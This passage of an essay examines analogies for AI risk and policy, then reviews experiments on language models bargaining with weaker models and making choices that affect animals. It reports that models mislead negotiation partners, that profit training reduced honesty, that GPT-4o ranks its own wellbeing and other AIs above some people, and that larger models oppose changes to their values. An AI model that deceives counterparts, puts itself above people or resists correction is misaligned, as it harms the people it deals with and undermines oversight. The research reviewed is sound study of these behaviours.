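The opposite mistake is to reject every precedent because AI is different. For example, someone might dismiss the fact that past technologies never caused human extinction on the grounds that none of them could think, or dismiss the delays and shortages that real projects run into on the grounds that a superintelligence would find a way round them. Each reply may be correct. But a person who answers every precedent this way is assuming whatever abilities the argument requires, and no evidence about existing systems could count against their view.

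Optimists can also use a difference as an excuse not to look at the details, for example by answering every animal comparison with "AI didn't evolve." That difference matters to whether AI would enjoy dominating others, but not to whether two populations can use the same electricity.

A difference between a precedent and the present case should count against the precedent only if it affects the cause of the outcome. Electricity didn't put everyone out of work, but that is weak evidence about AI, because electricity couldn't do people's thinking for them. Past delays in building power stations are harder to set aside, because concrete takes time to set no matter who designed the building. Anyone who thinks AI will avoid such delays should explain how.

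If neither gorillas nor past inventions are a good guide to AI, people have less evidence about what will happen and should become less sure of their predictions. Some people who reject these precedents instead become more confident in what they already believed.

### How a comparison can shape policy

Comparisons also affect what governments do. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas describes how such analogies have an effect at five stages: what inventors build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies lawmakers consider, and how courts apply the law.

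The first of these effects can last for decades. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers only as tools to think with. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the term "artificial intelligence" until 1987.

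A single word in an analogy can make one remedy seem better than another. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and countries should compete for it. If it is like sunlight, everyone should share it. If it is like labour, the people who produce it have a claim to be paid. Lawyers have also compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in war, and each comparison has different consequences under the laws of war.

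The effect of a metaphor isn't always large. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The "beast" group was more supportive of tougher law enforcement and the "virus" group put more weight on measures like those used in public health, but most people in both groups still preferred law enforcement.

Ecological comparisons could favour particular policies in the same way. Comparing AI to an invasive species suggests stopping it at the border and acting before it spreads, since an established invader is difficult to remove. Comparing it to a dog suggests licensing breeders and making owners pay for bites. A government that relied on the dog comparison might neglect to control copying, and one that relied on the invasive species comparison might overlook that companies are releasing AI on purpose.

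Maas suggests asking which other comparisons someone could have used, which features of AI each one hides, and what each implies for the law, rather than looking for the one correct metaphor. Those questions reveal an oddity in the legal literature, where lawyers who compare AI to an animal usually treat the AI as the less capable side. They assume it can act on its own but lacks human competence, so its owner must answer for what it does. That may work well for a delivery robot that knocks someone over, but it would be little use against an agent that its owner could no longer control.

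## How current AI models treat weaker agents and animals

Researchers can't yet observe an AI agent far more capable than people, but they can study how current models bargain with weaker models and make choices that affect animals. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

### What the weaker bargainer loses

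In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. The seller knew the wholesale price and the buyer had a budget. Each model played both roles against every other model, with instructions to get the best price it could. To measure the cost of using a weak agent, their baseline was deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, played both sides. They then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models, and compared the 39 negotiations that had succeeded in every pairing.

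Weak buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had paid, while weak sellers accepted prices 7–14% lower. The percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a shop paid $800 for something it could have sold for $1,000, selling it for 14% less would cut its profit from $200 to $60. The percentages are also based on average dollar amounts, so the houses affect them far more than the phones do.

Weak models also made mistakes that didn't depend on facing a stronger opponent. The smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases, while the DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI models did so in less than 3%.

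Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people and real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then did all the trading without human intervention. The company ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

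In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so each gap is around an eighth of that. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

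People with the weaker agent, Haiku, apparently didn't notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Anthropic also showed participants their results from all four runs without saying which model produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a moderate preference. Still, the ratings suggest that a loss of a few dollars per deal is hard to notice even when people can compare results, which people trading with a much more capable AI usually couldn't do.

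Newer and more capable models don't all bargain alike. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models play three bargaining games. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles. In one game, a player proposes how to split 100 units, and both players get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units when proposing to GPT-4.1 mini.

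### Exploitation or good bargaining

Ríos and colleagues call this pattern "dominance" and say that stronger models exploit weaker ones. But an opponent who cared only about money would accept a small share over nothing, so game theory would lead a proposer to expect to keep a large share. Zhu and colleagues had likewise told both agents to get the best price. In these experiments, the stronger model was mostly doing its assigned task well, and the weaker one could always refuse.

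Some behaviour came closer to exploitation. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers sometimes asked buyers for their budget and based their offers on it, even when the budget was above the listed price. Some buyers revealed their budget and accepted these offers, although they had been told not to reveal it unless necessary. Aggressive instructions seem to matter less than ability. In Project Deal, people who asked their agents to bargain hard got no clear benefit once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices.

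Models also mislead each other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some rounds, only one side knew the other's limit. Another model scored the better-informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). The averages were all close to 1, the score for misleading but technically true statements. In one negotiation, a seller who would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

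The deception didn't lead to better deals. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the uninformed buyer still got 70% of the available gain. The uninformed side tended to open with a more extreme offer, while the informed side conceded more. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use it to get better deals. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models in a strong position, with good alternatives to a deal and little time pressure, generally conceded more than models in a weak position.

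Training can remove this behaviour, so it would be a mistake to read it as restraint. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it got better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together reduced their combined gains, which in this game means more negotiations ended without a deal.

All of these markets had rules that neither side could break. A strong agent could talk a weak one into a bad price, but it couldn't take the goods without paying, so the experiments don't test whether a model would still trade if stealing were easier.

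### Whether models rank beings by intelligence

Animals can't bargain at all, so a model's attitude to them may be a better guide to how it would treat people it didn't need. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements expressing speciesism, or discrimination based on species. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

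The second figure is hard to interpret, because many of the statements describe things most people accept, such as enjoying a pigskin jacket. It measures agreement with a contested ethical view as much as cruelty. The pattern of answers is more informative, and suggests that the models learned Western customs along with the language. Models condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%. In a separate writing task, four models nearly always refused to continue sentences about killing or eating cats, dogs and dolphins, but usually continued the same sentences about pigs, cows and chickens.

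Another part of the study tested whether models rank beings by intelligence. Seven models had to choose whether a dying human or a dying chimpanzee would get the only dose of a medicine. Every model was neutral when the two had equal cognitive abilities, but five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when it was more capable. People given the same dilemmas in an earlier study favoured the human every time.

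An AI that cared about others in proportion to their intelligence might care much less about people than about itself or other AIs. But the dilemmas mentioned cognitive ability and gave the models little else to base a choice on. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that models might give the same weight to any feature a question emphasised, even an irrelevant one, and that the dilemmas may have been in the training data. In other dilemmas, which didn't mention ability, the models nearly always saved one human rather than 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than people showed. That may be because the models assume humans are more intelligent, or simply because they favour humans.

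In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in AI models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked each question in both orders, then calculated the set of outcome scores that best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The largest had a less than 1% chance of preferring outcome A to B, B to C and C to A.

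GPT-4o's scores also imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They rank its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

These rates depend on a formula as well as on the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the value of N units of something is a·ln(N) + b, and estimate a and b from the choices. If two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. If a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b, on a scale where scores run from about −3 to 3, gives an exchange rate of about ten to one. A moderate preference can therefore look like an extreme one. The formula also implies that saving the second life matters much more than saving the hundredth.

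The scores changed little when the questions were in another language, had typing errors or came in the middle of a programming task. But the models had to answer "A" or "B" and couldn't call two lives equal, and their answers had no consequences. When they could answer freely, the largest models chose their highest-scoring option a little over 60% of the time.

Larger models tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values. Whether resisting correction would make an AI safer or more dangerous depends on whether its values are good.

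### Paying to spare an animal

These tests ask models for opinions, as does AnimalHarmBench, a 2025 test in which one AI model grades others' answers to questions about harming animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) instead tested actions by having ten models book outings for customers who said nothing about animal welfare. In Seville, for example, the model could book a bullfight, a flamenco show or a tour of the cathedral roof.

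In a test of ten AI models acting as travel agents, Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harmful outings 64.7% of the time, about the same as the 65% expected from choosing at random. The other nine models did worse, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Low scores partly reflect good service, because the harmful outing was the closest match to the customer's request, and nobody has measured how human travel agents would do. When the instructions said that the travel company cared about people, animals and places, the models avoided harm 17 to 77 percentage points more often.

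The models also avoided some activities that harm animals much more often than others. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They avoided an activity more often when a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare, although 13 scenarios are too few to be sure of the pattern. If models learn which harms to avoid mostly from what people write, they may treat people much better than camels, because people write about human suffering constantly. Poor treatment of animals would then be only weak evidence about how the same models would treat people.

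*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the situation of an indifferent agent with complete power over a weaker population. Nine models each directed two tractors harvesting corn in a computer game. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually used two units of fuel. Hitting a rock used ten units. The models almost never hit rocks, so they evidently understood the choice.

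Under one set of instructions, the crew would be scored on crops, teamwork and morality, with no definition of what counted as moral. The other set left morality out. Both included an instruction to act as though the consequences were real. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animals they met.

| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
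| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, killed 17.8% when morality was mentioned and had no comparable second run. The last two models in the table can't reason step by step before answering. Reasoning seems to matter, because Haiku's figure rose from 4.5% to 94.3% when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

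Sparing the animals didn't prevent a good harvest. GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that spared animals most often, also harvested the largest share of its own corn, and no tractor ran out of fuel. In an example shift, each tractor started with 208 units of fuel, so going around every animal would have used roughly a tenth of the crew's supply. That is a far larger share than Christiano thinks an AI would give up by sparing humanity, but the fuel had no other use. Without a mention of morality, the models didn't show even the small amount of care that his argument requires. Some ran over animals even when going around them used no extra fuel.

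However, the study did not test human players, who might also run over a pig in a text-based game. Some models called the task a game in their reasoning. The instructions also said that running things over carried no penalty, which may have made it seem acceptable. Removing a short section on how to drive, which never mentioned animals, cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's killing rate from 39% to about 4%, even though the mention of morality stayed the same. Because the results are this sensitive to wording, a model's score is a poor guide to how it would behave in a different job. For example, among four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the kindest to animals as a travel agent but killed them most often as a farmer.

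All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones, which Brazilek and colleagues attribute partly to the farmed animals' economic value. If that is right, usefulness protected the farmed animals a little, as it protects livestock from extinction. Some models also killed more often when going around an animal took more fuel. As the fuel needed rose from one unit to eight, Sonnet 5's killing rate rose from 17% to 39%, while Terra still spared about 95% of the animals. Eight units of fuel is a small incentive compared with a planet's worth of energy, so the test can't show whether even Terra would keep sparing animals if it had to give up far more.

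The models had complete power over the animals but none over the people running the game. They couldn't keep the corn or use the fuel they saved, and they still depended on people for their chips and electricity. Their developers could also retrain them, which can make a model treat animals better or worse. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a small model that researchers had first trained to show compassion for animals. Further training to be a helpful assistant weakened that compassion more than further training in programming did.
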